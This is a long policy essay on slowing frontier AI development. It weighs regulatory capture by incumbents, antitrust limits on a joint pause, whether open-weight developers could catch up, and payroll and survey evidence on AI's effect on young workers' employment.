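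The statement, which Forbes (2026) printed in full, says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. AI could then transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The risks include large-scale job losses, and the opportunities include big gains in living standards. The statement concludes that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must start building the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people.

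Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia on leave at Anthropic, said that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, whereas AI may allow only a few years (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Supporters of a slowdown start from the same observation. Cunningham compared the situation to driving in fog. Most drivers slow down in fog, but *We Must Act Now* does not call on AI developers to slow down.

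Faster adaptation would not delay any cures, and a government could combine it with a slowdown. Daron Acemoglu signed the statement, and his model with Todd Lensman supports gradual adoption. But the objection about wasted time applies to this proposal too. If governments prepare only when a crisis forces them to, a request from economists will not be enough, and the statement proposes no particular law or programme to start with.

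Others do have specific proposals. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge asks supporters of the Sanders bill, "what do you plan to do with the time you've bought?" Purser wants Congress to improve unemployment insurance, support skilled trades that AI is less likely to replace, and fund a safety institute that can require tests of frontier models. Leicht favours a subsidy for hiring junior office workers, because each firm may otherwise leave it to others to train beginners.

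None of these measures requires slower AI. Some, such as better unemployment insurance, would be useful even if AI caused no job losses, which makes them easier to defend than a slowdown. But a hiring subsidy or a new testing agency takes time to set up, and Congress has had the opportunity to start since 2023.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Defenders of a slowdown can accept most of this history without giving up their proposal. When a government wastes extra time, it shows that time is not enough by itself, but time may still be necessary. To have its standards by August 2026, the EU needed both people to write them and enough time for those people to finish.

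This answer works only if governments use the extra time reasonably often. Suppose delaying AI by a year does society 10 units of harm, and a year of serious preparation does 50 units of good. The delay is then worthwhile if the government has more than a 20% chance of preparing seriously. Nobody knows the real chance, but the record since 2023 suggests it is higher for testing AI models than for helping displaced workers. A government could raise the chance by deciding beforehand what the time is for and what happens if the work is late.

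Local moratoria on data centres provide some evidence that extra time can be used well. Groton, a town in Connecticut, stopped the construction of data centres larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those larger than 12,500 (AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*). New York state has suspended environmental permits for the largest data centres for up to a year and given its environment department work to do in the meantime. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that such pauses succeed only if officials use them to gather data, make the industry more transparent and bring legislators, companies and residents together. Groton's task was easier than helping workers and institutions adapt to AI, since a town can limit the size of buildings without raising taxes or hiring teachers.

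## The objection that delay favours organised incumbents

According to this objection, a slowdown mostly strengthens whoever was strongest when it began. If a government uses the extra time to hold hearings and draft laws over two years, a company that wants a particular clause can keep a team of lawyers on it throughout, while a bookkeeper afraid of losing her job has to take a day off to testify. The strongest could be AI companies, established firms and professions, or governments in office, and they would not all want the same kind of delay.

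### What incumbents could gain

A slowdown could benefit the leading AI companies. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses much of its value when a rival releases a better one. If better models arrived every twelve months rather than every six, each would earn money for about twice as long, and the companies could spend less on competing with each other. Safety rules that came with the slowdown might also keep out new competitors. This would be regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the industry it is meant to restrain.

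Established firms and licensed professions would gain more from slow adoption than from slow research. A rule that a lawyer must approve every contract an AI drafts protects clients from mistakes, but it also helps lawyers keep their fees. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger (2013), in *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, found that 29% of American workers needed a licence for their job in 2008, and that having one was associated with about 18% higher pay. Clerks and call-centre workers rarely have licences, so a slowdown that relied on professional rules would do little for them.

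A government in office could use a slowdown to put off job losses, and the argument over who should pay for them, until after the next election. It could also gain influence over AI companies, because companies that depend on a president's goodwill have a reason not to annoy him. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on voluntary safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). President Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would choose someone to oversee it after consulting the industry (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

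### Why small groups often win

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few large companies can defeat millions of people. Everyone in a group benefits if the group gets the law it wants, including members who did nothing to help. A member will pay for the whole campaign alone only if

member's share of the gain × total gain > cost of the campaign

Suppose a rule that keeps out new AI companies earns the five leading companies $2 billion each and costs 100 million households $120 each. The rule makes the country poorer, because the households lose $12 billion in total and the companies gain only $10 billion. But each company gains enough to justify paying for a $50 million campaign by itself, while few households would spend a weekend fighting the rule to save $120, especially since one household's effort would hardly change the result.

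Olson thought large groups could organise if they forced people to join or offered members something others could not get. Professional bodies for doctors and lawyers do this, which is why a profession with hundreds of thousands of members can lobby as effectively as a small industry. Residents near a proposed data centre are organised because there are few of them and each has a lot to lose, so his theory also helps explain why local moratoria have been easier to win than national help for workers.

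None of this shows that delay makes the imbalance worse. An extra year might help workers more than companies, because the companies are already organised, while workers who have only just realised that AI threatens their jobs need time to form a union or a campaign. But in a later book, *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson argued that stable countries accumulate interest groups over time, and that these groups slow the adoption of new technology and the movement of workers and money to new uses. A long slowdown could therefore help workers organise and also create new groups with a reason to prolong it.

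George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, and that any industry with enough political power will use that power to keep out new firms or slow their growth. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways mainly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

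Airlines are the standard example of control over entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, approved no new trunk carriers (major long-distance airlines) in 40 years, according to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). The capture was long-lasting but not permanent, since Congress deregulated the industry in 1978 over the objections of most large airlines.

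### Who gains when a change stops halfway

In *Winners Take All* (1998), Joel Hellman found that the most damaging opposition to reform in post-communist countries came from people who had done well out of the first reforms, not, as reformers had expected, from people who had lost their jobs or savings. Managers who had taken over state factories stripped them of assets and resisted laws that would have stopped this. Bankers who profited from inflation opposed measures to end it, and local officials kept competitors out of their regions. These winners wanted the reforms to stop where they were, without a return to communism.

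Hellman compared 25 countries and found that those with more political competition, where governments were more likely to lose power, reformed further. That counts against the idea that a government needs protection from voters to carry out a difficult change.

A pause on training frontier models could create the same kind of halfway position. Companies could keep selling their existing models without worrying that a rival would release a better one, and employers could keep replacing staff. If the promised retraining never arrived, workers would bear most of the harm from AI while the companies benefited from weaker competition. The companies might then defend the pause and oppose the taxes meant to pay for retraining.

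Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in *Resistance to Reform* (1991) that a temporary arrangement can survive even when most people would gain from ending it. In their example, a reform would give 51 voters $5 each and cost the other 49 $1 each. If everyone knew who would gain, it would pass. But suppose only 49 of the winners know. The other 51 voters know that two of them will gain and 49 will lose, so each expects to lose about 76 cents:

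(2 × $5 − 49 × $1) / 51 = −$0.76

All 51 vote against it, and the country gives up a net gain of $206. Voters can repeal a bad reform passed by mistake once they see who lost, but they don't learn who would have gained from a good one they reject.

Most people don't know whether they would gain from a slowdown, which makes one harder to pass now. Once a pause is in place, the same uncertainty makes it harder to lift. A typist who can't tell whether the next generation of AI would take her job or give her a better one may reasonably vote to keep the pause.

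### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce in May 2018, is the best-studied recent case of a technology rule that may have helped large companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after enforcement began, websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

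Both changes had faded across the market as a whole by the end of 2018, but they persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Christian Peukert and colleagues, 2022), a study of about 110,000 websites over 18 months, also found that Google increased its share while suppliers in general lost business.

The effect on new products seems to have been larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimate that GDPR drove out about a third of the apps available and halved the number of new ones.

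A compliance department costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, and cautious customers may prefer a supplier that seems able to afford good lawyers. Both effects could occur with AI regulation. But the GDPR applied to companies of almost every size, and it regulated how they handled data rather than how fast they innovated. A rule that covered only the few companies training frontier models would spare most small firms, though it could still discourage a company close to the threshold from growing past it.

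### What AI money bought in the 2026 elections

According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), two networks of super PACs (campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums) spent $50.7 million on the 2026 congressional primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this (42%) supporting or opposing Alex Bores in one New York race. Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the state legislature, lost.

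The AI industry funded both sides. OpenAI's president and some of its investors funded the larger network, Leading the Future. Amodei gave $1 million to its rival, Public First, which favours tighter regulation. Anthropic also gave millions to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that none of it was spent on elections. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz are spending to block state AI rules and punish legislators who promote them. Much of the industry's money has therefore gone on opposing the kind of rules that are supposed to protect incumbents.

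A handful of donors with large stakes dominated the spending, but they disagreed about what they wanted it to achieve. This weakens the simplest form of the objection, that the big AI companies want delay, and fits Olson's theory better than Stigler's.

The money was also less useful once the public paid attention. Only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general election races, which Sledge attributes to anger about data centres and jobs. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October and still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The super PAC had also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, a practice that a campaign-finance watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. Organised groups have the most influence where few voters are watching, and a slowdown would move many decisions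 into technical committees that hardly anyone watches.

### Karpf's criticism and the companies' answer

Dave Karpf thinks the September 2026 call for pacing shows how this could happen. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that it has not led him to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The government would make other companies carry out the tests and audits that Anthropic already does, so Anthropic would have little to change while its rivals would have to catch up on paperwork as well as technology.

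Karpf's most specific criticism is of the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors governments place in banks, but those supervisors have the backing of a government that can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who depend on a company's permission, and who might earn several times more working there, could end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

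In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) would prefer the government to make AI companies pay when their products do harm. He argues that if companies were liable when their models hacked websites, they would slow down by themselves to avoid ruinous fines. The companies would then have no say in setting limits on how fast AI develops. But a fine that a large company could pay out of one month's revenue might bankrupt a new one, so liability could favour incumbents too. It also wouldn't help a clerk whose employer replaces her with AI that works perfectly.

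Amodei had expected this objection. In the September essay he writes that Anthropic has kept calling for regulation "even when this gets us accused of hype", doomerism or regulatory capture. The company accepted embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and it later delayed a training run on its own, which gave them six weeks to catch up. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would be unlikely to do that. When Anthropic proposed mandatory testing in June, it also proposed wage insurance and a larger safety net (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026), neither of which would keep a competitor out.

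However, the same essay presents coordinated pacing as a way for developers to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a sensible way to get leading companies to agree, but it also means that companies that start behind should not expect to catch up.

Whether Amodei is sincere matters less than it may seem. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans were good for business. The Baptists' sincerity did not reduce the bootleggers' profits, so the details of a pacing law deserve more scrutiny than the motives of whoever proposed it.

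Those details could harm open-source developers most. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares mandatory safety testing to letting brand-name drug makers design the approval process for generics. The comparison is unfair to testing in general, since a model's danger does not depend on who makes it, but it is a good reason not to let the leading companies write the tests.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

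Competitors that agree to improve their products more slowly look much like a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they usually condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without hearing any justification. A joint pause could fall into that category, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*.

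The legal risk depends on how binding the pause is:

| Form of pause | Legal risk | Would it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Probably not, since each fears the others will continue |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Medium | Perhaps |
| The companies sign an agreement with each other | High | More likely, if they can check and punish violations |

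Felstead notes that commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to work but are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

A good motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court called this argument an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. If public safety did not excuse the engineers, AI companies would probably do no better by arguing that bookkeepers needed time to retrain. A slowdown for the sake of workers would almost certainly have to come from a law.

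On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The complaint contains no leaked emails. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). It also uses Amodei's request for a narrow antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. Altman had replied that the companies need not wait for an exemption, and OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

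Saying "I agree" on social media falls short of a binding contract, and the companies could argue that each decided independently. They would still face years of litigation and might have to pay triple damages.

The companies' request for an antitrust exemption has little support. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption want barriers "that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The administration has since described the request as moat-digging, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics of big business also object to it, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The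 idea has had some support in Congress, where senators tried earlier in the year to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption. Several wanted the agencies to publish guidance instead, or to tell companies in advance whether they would challenge a particular plan. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Lawfare suggests copying the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Such an exemption would help laboratories warn each other about a dangerous model, but it probably would not cover an agreement to release fewer models.

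Felstead thinks the cleanest answer is for Congress to require developers to stop when a model passes a defined danger threshold, because developers who obey a law are not conspiring. Such a law would also let elected representatives, rather than the companies, control the pace of development.

### Why speed favours incumbents too

Someone who opposes a slowdown because it would protect large companies has to show that a race would be better for small ones. There is good reason to doubt this, because training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing power, and the companies with the most can run more experiments and serve more customers. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that AI markets are concentrated because of how the technology works, and would be even without regulation. They add that rules made in advance could help smaller firms that build on the large companies' models.

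AI that helps to build AI could widen the lead. Suppose the leading company's best model speeds up its research by 50%, while a follower's older model speeds up its research by only 30%. In one year the leader makes progress that would have taken 18 months at the old pace, and the follower makes progress that would have taken 15.6, so a gap of 3 months grows to 5.4. Limiting the use of AI in research could prevent this, so one form of pacing might help the company that is behind.

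Large companies can also buy a competitor before regulators have decided whether to stop them. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, and his co-author Kevin Frazier fear that AI will repeat the history of social media, where a few giants bought promising start-ups and regulators did not intervene. More time to examine each purchase would help, although Skrmetti and Frazier want to speed up regulators rather than slow down companies. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) draws a related lesson from American telephone companies, which could shut out competitors because they controlled lines that everyone needed. The owners of data centres may have similar power in AI, whether or not its development slows.

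Fast AI progress is more of a threat to established firms outside the AI industry. A start-up with cheap AI might take customers from a large law firm before the firm has reorganised. Governments could gain either way. A slowdown lets them put off hard decisions, but fast progress could give a ruling party powerful surveillance tools before courts or opposition parties work out how to restrain it.

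### Who would catch up?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the leading companies can charge. In early December 2026 the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A slowdown could close that gap, preserve it or make it five times as wide, depending on whom it covers.

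Measure progress in months at the current pace, and put the leader at 0 and the follower at −3. After a year:

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 12 | 9 | Leader 3 months ahead |
| Only the leader slows to half speed | 6 | 9 | Follower 3 months ahead |
| Everyone slows to half speed | 6 | 3 | Leader 3 months ahead |
| Nobody may build a model better than today's best | 0 | 0 | Level |
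| New developers need a licence before training, which takes a year | 12 | −3 | Leader 15 months ahead |

If only the leader slows down, the follower catches up in the time given by dividing the gap by the share of speed the leader gives up. A 3-month gap closes in 6 months if the leader halves its speed (3 / 0.5), but in 30 months if the leader slows by 10% (3 / 0.1).

These figures assume that the follower doesn't depend on the leader. But followers often copy published methods or train on a better model's answers, and they have less to copy as they get closer. Suppose the follower could keep up only 70% of its current pace alone, and that what it gains from copying shrinks in proportion to the gap. If the leader slowed to 80% of its current pace, the gap would shrink towards one month but never close. If the leader slowed to half its current pace, the follower would still overtake it,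 but after about nine months rather than six.

If every AI developer slows to half speed, the order stays the same and the leader's advantage lasts longer. A follower that was three months behind, for example, now needs six months to match the leader's current model, so customers who want the best model have to pay the leader for twice as long. A ceiling on capability has the opposite effect, because the follower reaches it three months after the leader and the lead disappears. A company that supports a speed limit but opposes a ceiling may have good safety reasons, but it is also choosing the rule that protects its position.

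A licence helps incumbents most. Suppose it costs a developer $50 million a year in testing and staff, on top of the year's wait. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and half the revenue of one that takes in $100 million. If the licence also required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release, it would rule out open weights.

Because Moonshot is Chinese, an American law could keep its models out of American offices but could not make it train them more slowly. A slowdown confined to the United States would therefore resemble the case in the second row of the table, even if Congress meant it to cover everyone. Adding a licence requirement would protect American companies from new competitors at home while Moonshot caught up with them everywhere else.

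## Whether slower AI research would slow job loss

A company that replaces half its customer service staff this winter may well use a model that has been on sale for a year. If most job losses happen this way, their pace depends on how fast organisations adopt the AI they can already buy, and slower research would do little for workers in the next few years. If employers instead cut jobs soon after each better model appears, slower research would protect workers directly.

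People who call for a slowdown often assume that employers react quickly. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post supporting the July statement on pacing, argues that rapid progress will strain a fragile society and that slowing down would give people a chance to adapt. But some signatories have a mild slowdown in mind. Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, signed the statement expecting progress to stay much faster than it is today. At that pace, workers would face more new AI capabilities each year than they do now.

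### What has happened to jobs so far

The best-known study of AI and employment, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which handles payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. It covers full-time staff at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, between 3.5 and 5 million people each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks, then compares how employment in each group has changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

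Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4%, so there is no sign of mass job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

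Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying them off, and base pay has barely changed. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising where people mainly use AI to help with their own work. In their summary *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that young workers have lost ground in jobs that rely on textbook knowledge, while experienced workers have gained in jobs that rely on knowledge learned through practice.

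Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much of this is due to AI. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and ADP's records overrepresent big firms and exposed occupations. The November 2025 version of their paper led with a 16% decline after adjusting for changes that affected a whole firm. That estimate has since become more sensitive to technical choices, so they now lead with the simple comparison.

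The main rival explanation is higher interest rates, which discourage hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that rates affect employment in general but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in jobs exposed to AI. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked.

Government data show a similar pattern for college graduates. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) rated majors by how exposed their graduates' usual first jobs are to AI, then used education and earnings records to see how later graduates fared. According to the Census Bureau's summary, employment among the most exposed graduates was initially 5 percentage points lower and earnings were 13% lower, partly because some had moved into lower-paying sectors.

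*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a larger estimate from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. They estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if growth had stayed on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. But April 2023 was only a month after GPT-4 came out, far too early for many employers to have replaced anyone with it, so the first part of the decline must have had other causes, such as firms undoing their heavy hiring during the pandemic, which the researchers also mention.

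### Studies that find little or nothing

The Budget Lab at Yale University looks at the whole labour market. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the mix of occupations should be shifting away from those most exposed to AI. According to Brookings, the lab's first report found mostly stability in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but this began before AI was in wide use (Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025)). The lab's update of 14 October 2026 still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

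The blogger Dave Friedman objects that the lab's job categories are too coarse to show AI changing the tasks within a job. This is a fair reply to the claim that AI has not changed work, but a weaker one to the claim that AI has not destroyed many jobs, because a worker whose tasks have changed is still employed.

Any effect of AI on jobs should have been easiest to find among students who graduated in the summer of 2026, since they were looking for junior office jobs after employers had begun using AI widely. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey to compare that June, July and August with earlier summers. Unemployment among 22- to 25-year-old graduates did not jump, nor did it rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two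 percentage points higher when it included graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

The studies conflict less than they appear to. A graduate who trained as a programmer and now works in a shop is missing from the exposed occupations in ADP's records, and probably earns less, but she isn't unemployed. The household survey also includes too few recent graduates to detect a small change reliably. But huge numbers of would-be programmers cannot be working in shops. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures showing that the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen only slightly in three years and was higher in 2017.

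Studies also disagree about pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations and found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in those where people use AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. The Stanford study found the reverse. In the Apollo study, wage growth fell most among service workers, which is surprising because people use AI mostly in offices. Both studies rely partly on Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, and TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*, a review of 28 widely cited studies, warns against relying on AI companies' data alone.

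The evidence suggests that AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some office occupations, by an uncertain amount, and that it has not yet caused widespread job loss.

### How many organisations use AI

Nearly half of American workers use AI at work, according to surveys that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. Moneycab's *Cognizant* (2026) puts the share at 43% in the United States and 25% in the European Union, though Cognizant, the consultancy that wrote the article, sells help with adopting AI. The EU's statistics office found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier.

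Americans use AI much more than Europeans do, even though both can buy much the same models. Differences in what the models can do therefore cannot explain the gap, so the reasons must lie with employers, workers, laws and languages.

These figures also overstate how far adoption has gone. An accountant who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts as a user, but nobody loses a job until the firm changes how it does its accounts. Adoption also does not rise smoothly with capability. In September 2026, the month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the number of firms newly adopting AI was 17% lower than in July, according to Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026). One month's figure may be noise, but it gives no sign that firms rush to adopt AI when a new model comes out.

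### Two readings

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei expects change to come too fast, and in too many occupations at once, for retraining to keep up. He describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do anything a person working remotely can do. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. In January 2026 Amodei thought such AI might be one or two years away. In May 2025 he had warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

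At a summit in India in 2026, Amodei and Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the software company Infosys, agreed that AI's benefits would depend on how widely people adopted it (Outlook India's *AI’s Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026)). But Amodei thinks organisations' slow adoption only postpones the disruption. A sufficiently capable model would also remove much of what makes adoption slow. A firm has to redesign its work to use a tool that does 60% of a clerk's tasks and makes odd mistakes in the rest, but it would have to change little to use one that reads the same emails as the clerk, asks questions when unsure and finishes the job. If old firms still hesitated, new ones could take their customers.

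Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they think the pace of human and organisational change will slow the transformation more than any lack of capability. For example, even if AI finds promising drugs faster, patients still have to wait years for clinical trials. They point out that some of the AI industry's fiercest critics share its leaders' assumption that capability decides everything, and so concentrate on slowing capability.

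*Lab vs. Life*, an essay on this school of thought, describes a process in which someone invents a method, someone builds a product with it, people start using the product, and organisations, laws and customs change to suit it. The later stages take so long because each stage needs feedback from the ones after it, and that feedback comes slowly in real life. DeepMind's AlphaZero needed about three hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human, whereas Waymo's self-driving cars, which have to be tested on real roads, took two decades of work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades in fields where mistakes can kill people.

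Ravi Kumar S, Cognizant's chief executive, belongs mostly with this second group. He published *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (2026) in TIME in September, and he has written elsewhere that what matters now is "conversion speed", or how fast companies turn AI capacity into results (Kumar). Cognizant earns money from that conversion, so he has an interest in making this argument. But he also wants to tax the use of AI, because he thinks it should amplify human labour rather than eliminate it (TIME's *Why Cognizant CEO Ravi Kumar S Wants to Tax AI Use* (2026)). Opposing slower research while taxing adoption is an unusual combination in politics, but it is close to the policy that Lehr and Restrepo's model supports.

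The payroll data allow a rough test of the two readings. The gap for young workers reached 15% in July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, which is an average of nearly half a percentage point a month. Over the next 11 months it grew by another four points, or just over a third of a point a month. METR's time horizon for AI, at its current rate of doubling, rose about eightfold in those 11 months. If job losses closely followed what the best models can do, the gap should have widened much faster than it did.

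This favours the second reading for the period so far, but it does not show what will happen next. Fairlie and Wu quote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as saying that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do any of the jobs firms were cutting. If he is right, employers have had good enough models for only about a year, and Amodei's prediction has barely been tested. On the other hand, Sam Altman has said he expected more displacement by now.

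### If training stopped tomorrow

The two readings are compatible, because job losses depend on what AI can do and on how many employers use it. As a simple approximation,

share of jobs lost = share of the work AI can do × share of employers that have reorganised around it

Suppose models can do 40% of the work in an occupation and 20% of employers have reorganised to use them, so 8% of the jobs have gone. Over the next three years, capability would normally rise to 70% and adoption to 50%.

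| Policy | Work AI can do | Employers that have reorganised | Jobs lost after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| Research at half speed | 55% | 50% | 27.5% |
| Adoption at half speed | 70% | 35% | 24.5% |
| Research stops | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Adoption stops | 70% | 20% | 14% |

Even if all AI research stopped, job losses would rise from 8% to 20% because employers would keep adopting the models already available. But the halt would still prevent more than half of the further losses. This result partly supports both sides of the debate over a slowdown, and which side it supports more depends on the occupation.

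If models can already do 80% of the work in a call centre and would reach 90% in three years, stopping research would reduce job losses there only from 45% to 40%. For electricians, AI might go from doing 5% of the work to 20% as robots improve, and stopping research would reduce job losses from 10% to 2.5%. A halt in training would therefore help people whose jobs are in danger now less than people who aren't yet worried about theirs.

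The table overstates the effect of a halt in one respect, because it is based on the assumption that models stop becoming more useful when training stops. Engineers would keep building better software around existing models, connecting them to company records and checking their answers, so the 40% would slowly rise. Open-weight models would also remain on people's computers regardless of the law.

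The table may also understate the effect of slower research on job loss. If Amodei is right that better models are easier to adopt, slower research would slow adoption too.

### What employers expect

Slower research could affect hiring before it affects anyone's use of AI. Revelio Labs points out that firms may change their hiring plans before they deploy AI, and that workers may change what they study because of what they expect from AI. A firm that expects AI to take over a job soon has less reason to invest in hiring a beginner.

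Suppose a new graduate costs an employer $40,000 more than she produces in her first year, and then produces $25,000 more than she costs in each later year. If the employer thinks AI will take over the job two years after she starts, it expects to lose $15,000 by hiring her. If a slowdown leads it to expect four years instead, it expects to gain $35,000 and would hire her, even though no one's use of AI had changed.

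The evidence fits this story fairly well, since most of the decline for young workers comes from reduced hiring. Job advertisements have also swung too quickly for technology to be the only cause. According to Revelio Labs, the gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations narrowed from 40% in July 2026 to 29% in September, and firms are unlikely to have abandoned AI in two months. If expectations explain much of the gap, slower frontier research would help young people more than the second reading implies. The slowdown would have to be long and believable, however, because a six-week delay would not affect an employer's decision about whether to take on a trainee.

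Slower research could also speed up job loss by changing what companies expect. A company may put off rebuilding its claims department around a model that it expects to be obsolete within a year. If the work costs $1 million and saves $600,000 a year until a new model makes it obsolete, the company loses $400,000 when models last one year and gains $200,000 when they last two. If research slowed enough for models to last two years, the company would go ahead, and its claims staff would lose their jobs sooner. Nobody has measured which of these effects is stronger.

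Students are reacting too. Goldman Sachs researchers matched graduates of more than 180 majors to the jobs they took and scored those jobs by automation risk. They think students may be leaving exposed majors faster than in earlier shifts, which took a few years (Fortune (2026)). The same kind of adjustment protected young women when telephone exchanges became automatic, but it depends on students believing the threat is real. A widely advertised pause might send some of them back to those majors.

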